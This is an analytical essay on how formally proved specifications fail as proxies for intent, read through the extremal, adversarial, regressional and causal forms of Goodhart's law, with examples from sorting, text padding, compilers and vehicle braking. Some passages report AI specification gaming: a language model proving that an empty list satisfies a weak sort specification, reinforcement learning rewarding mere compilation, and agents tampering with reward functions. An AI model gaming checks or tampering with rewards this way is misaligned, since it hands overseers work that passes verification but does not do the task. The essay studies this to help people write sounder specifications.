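# Extremal and Adversarial Goodhart Effects on Formally Specified Properties

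## Formal specifications and the four Goodhart effects

Formal verification is the use of computer-checkable mathematical proof to show that a program or other system meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of which behaviours the system may show. Engineers apply the method to only a tiny fraction of all software, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A benchmark for vericoding*, because it takes much more labour than ordinary programming. The advantage of verification over testing is that a proof covers every input, whereas each test tries only one. Hillel Wayne's *Let's Prove Leftpad* gives a contrived function that adds two numbers correctly unless they are 12,976 and 14,867, in which case it subtracts. Testing random pairs of 16-bit integers would take something like 500 million tries for a 10% chance of hitting the bug. With verification, the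 bug would make it impossible to prove that the function always returns the sum.

A specification is a proxy for the intent, which is whatever the people who commissioned the system wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A proof covers only the specification. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, describes how such proxies fail when people turn them into targets. Two of its forms, extremal and adversarial, bear most directly on proved properties.

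### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Take a routine that receives a list of whole numbers and should return the same numbers in increasing order: 3, 1, 2 goes in and 1, 2, 3 comes out. Suppose its specification consists of one condition on the output list, ys:

for all positions i < j in ys, ys[i] ≤ ys[j]

A postcondition is a condition that a program must make true by the time it finishes. If the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no pair of entries that could be out of order. This one-line proof is correct, but the program is useless. A University of Washington course slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a second wrong program for the same condition, which overwrites an array of n entries with the numbers 1 to n. Both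 programs pass because the postcondition doesn't mention the input.

A specification that only requires the output to be in order can be fixed by adding a second clause. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter from the online textbook series Software Foundations, defines a correct sorting algorithm as one whose output is in order and is a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input. *Working with Specifications*, a Northeastern University lecture, gets the same effect by requiring each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. If the entries are records with a sort key, and the user wants records with equal keys to keep their original order, the specification needs a further clause.

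The empty-list program has also appeared in practice. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification, for a routine that sorts a list and removes duplicates, did refer to the input. It required a number x to be in the result exactly when x was in the input and occurred once *in the result*. If the result is empty, both sides of that equivalence are false for every x, because nothing is in an empty list or occurs once in it. The equivalence therefore holds, and one model submitted the empty list with a valid proof.

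Part of the trouble is that specifications deliberately leave out the details of the algorithm. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a program specification as a proposition about input and output only. Any correct method can therefore satisfy it, whether insertion sort or quicksort, but so can any incorrect method that the conditions fail to exclude.

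Most specifications also contain assumptions, which are conditions on the inputs or surroundings that must hold for the guarantee to apply. For a single function, these are called preconditions. Insertion sort sets aside the first element, sorts the rest, and inserts the element where it belongs. The insertion step has the precondition that the list it receives is already in order. Inserting 3 into the list 5, 1 gives 3, 5, 1, which is out of order but does not violate the step's specification, because the precondition did not hold. The correctness proof for the sort must show that the precondition always holds when the insertion step runs. The empty list is in order, and inserting an element into an ordered list leaves it ordered, so by induction every list comes out in order. A similar argument shows that no element goes missing.

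A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, users build proofs with tactics, which are small programs that automate the reasoning. Each tactic must output a complete proof in Lean's core logic, and a minimal program called the kernel checks it. A faulty tactic may waste a user's time, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

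The kernel belongs to the trusted base, which is everything a proof takes for granted. For running code, the trusted base usually also includes the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 extended their proof to the compiled binary, so users need not trust the compiler or the linker. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults could still remain in handwritten assembly, cache handling and boot code, which people review manually. In his newsletter Computer Things (*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, 2025), Wayne considers bugs in the prover far rarer than every other way in which verified code goes wrong. The other ways mostly concern what someone chose to prove.

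### Permitted, wanted and foreseen

Let a behaviour be a situation together with what the system does in it. For the sorting routine, a behaviour is an input list paired with an output list. *S* is the set of behaviours that the specification permits, and *W* is the set that people want. *D*, the design regime, is the set of situations that the specification's writer had in mind.

A proof establishes that *B*, the set of everything the system can do, lies inside *S*, but people hoped to learn that *B* lies inside *W*. This follows if *S* contains nothing outside *W*; otherwise, *B* may lie inside *W*, but only by luck. The gap is *S* minus *W*. With the one-clause specification and the input [3, 1, 2], *W* contains a single output and *S* contains infinitely many, including [1, 2, 3], the empty list, and [7, 7, 9]. A specification is weak if some incorrect system satisfies it. Adding the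 permutation clause closes the gap for plain numbers and so makes the specification more faithful, meaning that it covers more of what the intent requires.

*S* can also exclude outputs that *W* contains. If the writer had used a strict < instead of ≤, no routine could meet the specification on a list with a repeated number, because *S* would exclude the correctly sorted list. This kind of error creates extra work, but people tend to find it because the proof of a correct program fails and somebody has to find out why, whereas an error that enlarges *S* makes proofs easier and draws no attention.

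Preconditions also enlarge *S*, because a guarantee of the form "if the input is in order, the output is in order" permits any output for an input that is out of order. How much harm this does depends on which situations the system meets, and therefore on *D*. The gap in the sorting example is well inside *D*, since 3, 1, 2 is an ordinary input. In other cases, *S* and *W* agree throughout *D* and differ only outside it.

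### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, later argued that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a small formal model.

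In this setting, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M. Both assign a number to each state of the world. The regulator picks a threshold c and keeps every state in which M is at least c. A specification is the simplest case. M is 1 for a behaviour that meets the specification and 0 for one that doesn't, and c is 1, so the regulator keeps exactly *S*, the set of behaviours that meet the specification.

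In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise X. Selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise, so the chosen states are good but not as good as they look. If G and X are independent and have the same normal distribution centered on zero, states that score 4 on the proxy have an average goal value of 2. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player, who is shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

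In **extremal Goodhart**, states where the proxy is extreme may differ from the ordinary states where people saw the proxy and goal go together. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this effect into two kinds.

In *model insufficiency*, the same law holds everywhere and the proxy is a simplified version of it. The proxy is M = G(s) + G′(s), where G(s) is the true goal and G′(s) can be read as the error that the simplification introduces. Suppose the true goal is s − 0.01s³, and someone who has seen only small values of s uses s as the proxy. At s = 1 the proxy is off by about one per cent. The goal peaks near s = 5.8, and beyond that point increasing the proxy lowers the goal. At s = 10 the proxy is 10 and the goal is zero. Better data or a richer formula could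 in principle have revealed the cubic term from the start, though a term that small is hard to detect over a narrow range of s.

In a *change in regime*, the relation itself differs from one region to another:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Someone can learn the first line perfectly and still know nothing about y. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built to measure. Measured speed tracks damage well up to that limit and badly above it, and readings from calm days would not show the change, however many were taken.

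In the **causal** effect, the regulator intervenes instead of only selecting among states as in the first two effects, and the intervention breaks the link between M and G. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises M directly without improving learning. The regulator may also act on a common cause of M and G, or on a step between them. The effect doesn't require ignorance. Someone who fills a valley with windmills because the wind there is strong changes the wind, even if the original measurements were flawless.

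In **adversarial Goodhart**, a second agent with its own goals exploits the regulator's reliance on M. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X. The agent sees this choice and then selects states by its own measure, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is what the agent wants. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all states, because the positive and negative values of X cancel out. But the regulator keeps states with a high M_R, which tend to have a high X. Among those states, a high M_A does go with a high G_A, so the regulator's selection helps the agent get what it wants. In another variant, the regulator rewards the agent for raising M, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator never considered, as in the story (possibly a legend) of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

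The four effects often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and the boundaries between them are debatable. Some matter more than others for proved properties. The regressional effect matters little, because a checker's verdict on a proof doesn't fluctuate the way a noisy measurement does. Causal effects do arise, for instance when a programmer deletes postconditions until the proof goes through, but anyone can see this by comparing the old and new specifications. The remaining differences between *S* and *W* are systematic, and a system encounters them either because its situation has left *D* or because something has searched for them.

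### Why a proved property is still a proxy

Leftpad is a function that adds characters to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given length, usually so that columns line up. Wayne's project Let's Prove Leftpad collects formally verified versions of it, written in many proof systems. In *breaking provably correct leftpad*, Plant ran several of them on text with unusual characters, padding with hyphens to a length of 10. For comparison, he added an unverified Swift version written by ChatGPT. The table gives the number of hyphens each version added.

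| Input | Plant's expected answer | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust | Swift (unverified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treble clef | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| A Hebrew letter with vowel and chant marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| "résumé", each é stored as one unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| "résumé", each é stored as e plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The proofs were all correct. In Wayne's account, they establish that the output has length max(n, len(s)), where n is the requested length, len(s) is the length of the original text, and length is defined by the language. Haskell and Lean count Unicode code points, and an accent can be a code point of its own. Java counts 16-bit units, and a treble clef takes two. Rust, as Plant used it, counts bytes. He admits that he picked the conversion that made Rust look worst; another would have matched Haskell and Lean. Swift counts characters as a reader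 perceives them. The user wanted text that takes up n columns on the screen, and Computer Things calls string length "a rough proxy" for that.

Here *D* is roughly plain English text, where the counts of bytes, code points, characters and columns are equal and *S* and *W* coincide. The case resembles a change in regime, in that the difference between proxy and goal is zero on one side of a boundary and nonzero on the other. The boundary doesn't depend on input size. A single Hebrew letter is enough to cross it, so an "extremal" input can be dangerous without being large.

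Wayne gives several reasons why a developer might not prove the stronger property. Sometimes the developer meant the code for one use and other people put it to another. Sometimes the property is too hard to prove; the core Unicode specification runs to 1,243 pages. Sometimes it is too hard to express, since whether a reader sees two lines as aligned may depend on the font and the operating system. Plant had this problem with his own reference answers, where he wanted to use a flag emoji, but it takes up double width even in a fixed-width font, so his idea of the right answer was wrong too. And sometimes people forget something. Well-known informal proofs of binary search treated integers as unbounded, but in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. Wayne classes that case as a wrong property but concedes that it could equally count as a wrong assumption. In his reply to Plant,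 he says that "correct", in formal methods, always means "conforms to a certain specification under certain assumptions".

The theorem guarantees that *B* stays inside *S* however hard anyone searches. Goodhart's law concerns statistical regularities, and the one that fails here is that programs inside *S* usually lie inside *W* as well. That regularity held because of who was writing the programs. Someone writing a sorting routine wants the same numbers back in order and would never think of returning nothing. With such programmers, even the one-clause postcondition is useful, because it catches honest mistakes.

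An optimiser is any process that searches many candidates and keeps the one that scores best, whether or not it has goals of its own. If the score is whether the checker accepts the program, a program that always returns an empty list is about the simplest candidate that passes, so passing is very weak evidence that a program sorts anything. An adversary is an agent whose goals differ from those of the specification's writer and who acts with knowledge of the specification. It can do more harm than an optimiser because it can exploit whichever part of the gap between the specification and the writer's intent suits its goals.

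No proof can certify that the gap is empty, because *W* exists only in people's heads until somebody writes it down, and what they write is another specification. seL4's developers warn that the proved properties may not capture everything users expect of the kernel. *Insertion Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter recommends stating a specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, which catches mistakes in formulation but helps less with omissions. For example, the chapter gives three definitions of an ordered list, one comparing neighbours and two comparing all pairs of positions, and the empty list satisfies all three.

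## Deciding which effect a failure shows

Manheim and Garrabrant defined the four effects for metrics that can take many values, such as exam marks and wind speeds. A system either has a proved property or lacks it, and this difference changes how much each effect matters.

### The effects on a yes-or-no property

The regressional effect barely affects a single proof, because a checker's verdict doesn't fluctuate, but it matters when people use noisy estimates to rank candidates that have all passed. Suppose a team has proofs that each of 50 drone controllers keeps the drone at least 1 metre from any wall, and it picks the controller with the largest average clearance in simulation. The 1-metre minimum is certain, but each average is estimated from a limited number of simulated flights, and the highest of the 50 estimates is probably partly due to luck. If every controller really averages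 2 metres and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the winner will appear to average about 2.2 metres.

How much harm this does depends on how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on the tails of the true goal's and the error's distributions. If the goal has the heavier tail, selecting harder still finds better candidates. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, selecting harder becomes useless and then harmful. For the drones, a simulator that is always off by a few centimetres would do little damage. One that is nearly always exact but occasionally overstates the clearance by 5 metres would do more, because candidates with overstated clearances would fill the top of the ranking.

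Ranking by the number of properties proved has a different problem, because an empty property counts as much as a useful one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) compared tools that write specifications for programs. The tool with the highest verification rate, Houdini, achieved it mostly with preconditions that no valid input meets. Of all the specifications that verified, 25.7% scored zero on every measure of how much behaviour they captured. The error is systematic, so more checks of the same kind won't average it out. *Verification Trap* (2026) found something similar when using automatically written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. Adding tests did not systematically reduce the wrong choices, because the extra tests came from a source with the same false premise about the task.

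Training can also introduce a graded score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a reward that gave a model partial credit for code that compiled but did not verify, and lists optimising for compilation as one of the resulting failure modes.

A failure shows a causal effect when the system interferes with the measurement that the property refers to. For example, a cooling system might provably keep a server room's thermometer from reading above 30°C by blowing cold air straight at it, while the servers overheat. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* calls this kind of failure tampering. It describes a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds, in which an agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area but can alter the reward function so that it rewards rocks. Tampering is possible only if the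 system can affect the measurement. A sorting routine has no such measurement to tamper with, because its postcondition refers to the output list itself.

Extremal and adversarial effects survive even a perfect proof about the right quantity, because both lie in the gap between the specification and the intent. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a formal specification sound when every input-output pair it accepts is also acceptable under the informal description, which amounts to saying that the gap is empty. Soundness of a proof checker is a separate matter, and mixing up the two gives false comfort. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on generating and checking answers, rates a verifier v by its worst case:

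α† = sup P(v accepts g), taken over all wrong candidates g

The paper counts proof checkers among the robust verifiers because their soundness limits false acceptance no matter how someone found the proof. This is correct if "wrong" means violating the specification, because α† is then zero for a sound checker. But if "wrong" means violating the intent, α† is 1 if someone can write a program that violates the intent and prove that it meets the specification, since the checker will always accept it.

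### Four questions, in order

When a system with a proved property does something unwanted, four questions narrow down the cause:

1. Did the system really satisfy the specification, or did something fool the checker?
2. Did an assumption fail?
3. Was the situation outside *D*, the range of situations the writer had in mind?
4. Would the failure be as likely if someone had drawn the candidates without regard to the specification?

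The question about the checker comes first because the others depend on the theorem being true. If a faulty checker accepted a bad proof, or a compiler bug changed the program afterwards, the behaviour lies outside *S* and rewriting the specification won't help. An investigator can test for this by running the failing case on the deployed system and comparing the result with the specification's conditions by hand. Any mismatch suggests a fault in the trusted base. The investigator should also ask at this stage whether the system acted on the measurement, as the cooling system did.

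If an assumption failed, the guarantee did not apply. An assumption can fail because of the weather, because someone installed the system in a new place, because an attacker made it fail, or because the system itself made it fail. Each cause calls for a different response, so the remaining questions are still worth asking about the assumption.

The hardest question to settle is often whether the situation was outside *D*, because few specifications come with a record of what their writers had in mind. The example inputs in the documentation and the original test data provide some evidence. After an accident, people may also sincerely believe they had considered a case when they hadn't, or the reverse.

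Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* divides failures more finely, by why someone's model of the world failed. In a *learning failure*, the model was wrong from the beginning. In a *transfer failure*, it was right at first but out of date by the time anyone acted on it. In a *non-interference failure*, the action itself made the model wrong. A sorting postcondition that never mentions the input is a learning failure, because it is already inadequate for the input 3, 1, 2 when it is written. A text-padding function that moves from English to Hebrew is closer to a transfer failure, and the cooled thermometer is a non-interference failure.

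The last question is meant to detect a search, and "candidates" means whatever the search chose among, which might be programs if a code generator produced the system, or inputs if an attacker supplied them. Answering it requires a comparison group. For a sorting routine, one could describe the task in plain English to programmers who have never seen the formal postcondition, and count how many of their programs return an empty list. For inputs, the comparison group can be ordinary traffic from the logs. If the failure is much rarer in the comparison group, something was selecting for it or for a property that goes with it. *Odds Law* makes the same distinction, between generators whose errors do not depend on the verifier and generators that optimise for acceptance.

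The answers about *D* and about the search are independent of each other, which gives four outcomes for a behaviour that really is in the gap:

| | As likely without regard to the specification | Much rarer without regard to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Inside *D* | Ordinary mistake in the specification | An adversary or optimiser found a hole in familiar territory |
| Outside *D* | Extremal | Extremal, with an adversary or optimiser behind it |

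This use of "extremal" is slightly wider than Manheim and Garrabrant's, in which selection on the metric pushes the system into the unfamiliar region. A verified component can also get there because somebody installs it somewhere new, perhaps with more confidence than usual because it came with a proof. In both cases, the proof is equally uninformative about how the system behaves in that region.

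### Two invented cases

The only proved property of a vaccine refrigerator's controller is that the compressor starts within ten seconds whenever the sensor reads above 8°C. A clinic keeps the refrigerator in an unheated shed, the shed drops to −15°C one night, and the vaccines freeze.

The compressor behaved as the theorem describes, so the failure did not come from fooling the checker. The theorem assumed a working sensor and mains power, and both assumptions held. The specification's writer had pictured a heated room, so the shed was outside *D*. For comparison, most refrigerators from makers who never saw this specification would also lack a heater and would have frozen the vaccines, so this failure is extremal. The specification needed a minimum storage temperature, or at least a stated range of room temperatures.

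Now take an online shop that gives every new account a £10 voucher and has proved that it never accepts the same voucher code twice. A customer places a £40 order, paying £10 by voucher and £30 by card, and then cancels it. The shop refunds £40 to the card. The customer does this with 300 accounts and makes £3,000.

The shop never accepted a code twice, and its database lost no records, as assumed. Cancellations happen every day, so the situation was well inside *D*. But suppose that about one in a hundred ordinary voucher orders ends in cancellation, while all of this customer's do. The customer knew the rule and had a different goal from the shop's, so the failure is adversarial.

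An honest customer who changes their mind also gets £10 too much. The flaw in the specification is the same, but this incident is an ordinary mistake and costs the shop very little. The diagnosis applies to an incident and can't be made from the specification alone. A shop that estimated its losses from honest cancellations alone would have been roughly right until someone first searched for the flaw deliberately.

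### How selection multiplies a rare failure

A search can greatly increase the chance of choosing an unwanted program. Suppose 10,000 candidate programs all satisfy a specification. Fifty of them are unwanted, and all 50 use fewer computing resources than any of the other 9,950. Picking a program at random gives an unwanted one 0.5% of the time, while a search that finds the program using the fewest resources always gives an unwanted one.

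Now suppose that a tool draws n candidates independently and keeps the cheapest. The result is a good program only if every one of the n draws was good, which has probability 0.995^n. The probability of failure is therefore

1 − 0.995^n

This probability is about 5% for n = 10, 39% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 1,000, and it first exceeds 50% at n = 139. The specification, the proofs and the pool of programs are the same in every case. A test engineer who sampled at random from the pool would correctly report that 99.5% of the programs are fine, yet with n = 1,000 the tool would nearly always deliver a bad one.

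The example assumes that every draw is equally likely to produce any of the 10,000 programs and that the tool may draw the same one twice. Neither assumption matters much; without repeats, the figure for 1,000 draws rises from 99.3% to 99.5%. The assumption about cost matters a great deal. The table shows how often keeping the lowest-cost program from n draws fails when the costs of the unwanted programs change.

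| Draws | All 50 unwanted programs are cheapest | One is cheapest, the other 49 are dearest | Cost is unrelated to being unwanted | All 50 are dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 39% | 1.0% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.5% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

Searching harder does no harm if a program's cost is unrelated to whether it is unwanted, and it helps if unwanted programs have high costs. The case with one low-cost unwanted program is the most misleading. A trial with ten draws looks safer than picking at random because the tool avoids the 49 high-cost failures. The danger shows only in a larger search, and an exhaustive search is certain to fail.

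It is often reasonable to expect unwanted programs to run quickly, because a program that skips the task saves the time the task would take. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the completions that verified were often short, and one way to satisfy a weak postcondition was to return a constant. This depends on the specification, though. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) had AI agents write faster versions of existing functions and prove each one equivalent to the original. Under that requirement, an agent can't save time by leaving out part of the result. The remaining gap between the specification and what was intended comes mostly from faults in the original, which the faster version inherits, and from anything the definition of equivalence leaves out.

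Large searches are also common. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from language models, and its filters included unit tests.

When tests are the filter, failures can become more frequent even if nobody ranks the candidates by cost. In the example above, a tool that kept the first accepted program would fail 0.5% of the time however long it ran. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that, across many programming tasks, false positives became more likely as the attempts went on. Easy tasks are finished after a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a false positive does enough harm compared with the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero.

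The same work found that a model's accuracy on a single attempt was strongly correlated with its false-positive rate, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this on three sets of programming problems. The 0.5% in the example therefore depends partly on who or what produces the candidates, and a figure measured on human programmers or on one model may not hold for another model.

### Overlap between the effects, and objections to the taxonomy

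In the example of the 10,000 programs, nobody wants a bad result, but the failure depends entirely on a search. It isn't obvious whether to call the failure adversarial, partly because of the taxonomy itself.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary may create extremal effects, make regressional ones worse, or intervene causally. A failure can be both extremal and adversarial, because the first term describes where it occurs and the second describes who brought it about. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of electricity markets that set production and prices by a known optimisation method. The owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance so that the method produces prices in the owner's favour, as the energy company Enron legally did. This is a causal intervention because the owner changes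 the supply that the method takes as given.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, objected that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. It also argued that the regressional effect isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure at the top of the scale as in the middle, and its relationship to ability hasn't collapsed. The third objection was that the taxonomy defines the adversarial effect in terms of agents and the others statistically, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap and that none is missing.

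The critic largely stands by the objection about the regressional effect, and accepting it causes no problem for proved properties. The critic has softened the other two objections, and now considers "adversarial" a good category that needs subdividing and the mixed definitions probably the best that anyone can do. One proposed subdivision would separate agents that corrupt the information their overseer receives from agents that exploit a badly chosen target. For a proved property, asking whether something fooled the checker already separates the two.

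Manheim replied under the post that he and Garrabrant had said from the start that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He added that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His 2018 paper includes a case of pure miscoordination, called accidental steering, in which several agents each push a quantity by less than a threshold a and together push it past a. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon once raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars by reacting to each other. The same could happen with proved properties. If ten machines each provably draw less than 2 kilowatts and share a circuit rated for 15, all ten theorems can be true when the fuse blows. This failure is extremal because it involves many agents but no adversary.

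Mateusz treats the adversarial effect as a special case of the environment having changed between learning and acting, but warns in the same post that precautions against random noise will probably fail if an opponent chooses the noise. That seems a good reason to keep a separate category for the adversarial effect. If customers had merely changed their habits, the shop with the vouchers could have estimated its losses from past cancellations, but it could not once somebody was exploiting the rule.

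People also use the labels loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a break between reward and usefulness as regressional Goodhart and argues that the break is structural, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional effect comes from noise. A reader who finds one of these terms in an incident report should check it against the description of what happened.

### Optimisers without goals

Compilers are a good test of how to tell the two effects apart. A C programmer who has finished with a secret key may write zeros over the memory that held it. The program never reads that memory again, so an optimising compiler treats the write as a "dead store", one with no effect on the program's inputs and outputs. As *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) explains, most compilers will remove it. The key then stays in memory, where an attacker may find it. The compiler still meets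 its specification, which requires the compiled program to have the same input-output behaviour as the source.

On a strict reading, this failure is extremal. The specification's writer considered only observers who see inputs and outputs, and someone who can read leftover memory is outside that range. The failure isn't adversarial, because an adversary must have goals and a compiler has none of its own. It removes dead stores regardless of what data they erase. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* also puts such cases under extremal. Its example is a simulated boat that should follow a racetrack but instead circles, hitting the same reward blocks. The post expresses uncertainty about how adversarial effects fit its scheme, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal.

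On a wide reading, any search that ends up in the gap is adversarial, whatever drives it. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper gives this some support. Among the adversarial effects it lists a "non-causal cobra effect", in which the regulator changes an agent's goal to include the regulator's metric:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R

If the old goal is zero, the agent only maximises the metric, which fairly describes an optimising tool. Manheim's later paper likewise requires no malice and assumes no particular type of agent, although in its definition of adversarial optimisation the opponent "intentionally" selects cases where the victim's model does badly. Practitioners also talk about tools as opponents. Simon, Chisnall and Anderson write in *What you get is what you C* that security engineers "have been fighting with C compilers for years".

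The strict reading is better for naming a failure because the two effects have different remedies. Suppose someone changes the scoring in the example of the 10,000 programs so that the 50 unwanted programs score worst. A tool that keeps the best-scoring of 100 draws now almost never fails. A saboteur who can choose freely among the same 100 draws still finds an unwanted program 39% of the time, because the saboteur ignores the score. If changing the score makes the failure disappear, an optimiser caused it.

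Once an engineer supplies the missing security requirement, nothing in a compiler's objective rewards finding another way to leak the key. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* supplies it by inserting an artificial read of the buffer after the zeros are written, in a form the compiler can't analyse, so the compiler treats the zeros as useful and keeps them. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) leaves the compiler's optimisations alone and checks each run of the compiler for the security property, using evidence that the compiler produces along with the program.

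The wide reading is safer, though, for judging how likely a failure is. A strong enough optimiser will find an easy but unwanted candidate almost as reliably as an adversary would, so a tool's lack of harmful intent is no reason to expect a rare failure to stay rare.

Some systems are still hard to classify. A language model that reads a specification and writes a program for it has the knowledge an adversary would have, but people disagree about whether such models have goals. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is useful for disputed cases because it doesn't require an opinion on what the system wanted.

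One incident can also contain two failures. Suppose a compiler removes the code that overwrites a key with zeros, and an attacker then steals the key from memory. The compiler's part is extremal and the attacker's is adversarial. Restoring the overwrite fixes that vulnerability, but the attacker may look for another.

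## Checking a property beyond the conditions it was written for

A proved guarantee no longer applies when one of its assumptions fails, so anyone who relies on it needs to know under what conditions each could fail and what the system would do then. For a simple braking rule, school physics is enough to work out both.

### A braking rule on dry road and on ice

Suppose a car brakes as hard as it can once its sensors detect an obstacle, and its engineers have proved that it stops in time if the obstacle is at least 35 metres away. At speed v, the car travels vt metres during its reaction time t. Braking with deceleration a then takes another v²/(2a) metres, so the stopping distance is

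vt + v²/(2a)

At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), t = 0.5 s and a = 8 m/s² (hard braking on dry asphalt), the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 m. On ice, where a might be 2 m/s², it is 10 + 100 = 110 m. The proof is still valid, but its guarantee does not apply on ice.

A clear 35 metres guarantees that the car stops in time only if the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s². Manheim and Garrabrant would call a drop below that threshold a change in regime. Tests on dry asphalt would not reveal that the guarantee fails there, however many were run.

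An engineer can find a proof's assumptions by listing everything the derivation takes as given. The speed, reaction time and deceleration are easy to spot in the formula. Two other assumptions, that the obstacle stands still and that the sensors detect it from 35 metres away, don't appear there. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the speed at which the car and the obstacle meet.

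| Assumption | Proof | Reality | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 7.1 m/s |
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 17.3 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 9.8 m/s |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 22 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| Detection distance | 35 m | 25 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Obstacle | stands still | approaches at 5 m/s | 16.3 m/s |

The rule has no margin, so every one of these changes causes a collision. With 25 metres left after the reaction time, the car hits the obstacle at √(50(8 − a)) m/s, so the first small losses of braking raise the impact speed most. Losing 1 m/s² of braking gives about 40% of the impact speed that losing 6 m/s² gives, and a 10% downhill gradient reduces braking by about 1 m/s².

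On ice, solving 35 = 0.5v + v²/4 gives v = 10.9 m/s, so the car can still stop within 35 metres from about 39 km/h. A more useful theorem would leave a as a variable and guarantee safety whenever vt + v²/(2a) is no more than the detection distance. The car could then slow down on ice to meet this condition, provided that it checks its grip as it drives, which engineers call run-time monitoring.

Makers of automated vehicles write down part of *D*, the situations their designers had in mind, as an "operational design domain". Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, advises testing at the edge of this domain as well as inside it, for example by checking what a vehicle designed only for snow-free roads does when it starts to snow. His company sells verification tools, so he has an interest in more testing, but the braking table supports the advice. He also recommends combining many unusual conditions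 in the same test. His example is a Cruise robotaxi that collided with a fire engine running a red light on the wrong side of the road. A table that changes one assumption at a time would miss such a case.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) extends this kind of reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its aim is that an automated car should never cause an accident, which is less than passengers want, since other people can still drive into them. When one car follows another, the gap must be at least

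v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate by up to a_max in that time, and then brakes with at least b_min. The front car brakes with at most b_max. If the front car stands still and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the braking rule above.

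Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, without accelerating in that time. On a dry road, where both brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 10 m. On ice, where both brake at 2 m/s², it is still 10 m, because the front car also needs longer to stop. But if the front car is on a dry patch and the rear car is on ice, the gap must be 10 + 100 − 25 = 85 m. The important assumption is therefore how much grip differs between the two cars, which is harder to know than the weather. If the front car hits something solid and stops dead, it no longer travels 25 m while braking, so even the dry-road gap rises to 35 m.

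Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) made similar criticisms in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, pointing out that the terms of the formula depend on the road's geometry, the weather and the state of the vehicle, all of which can change while the car is braking. A car that assumed the worst about everything would keep such long gaps that it would be of little use in traffic, and it still couldn't guarantee safety in some situations.

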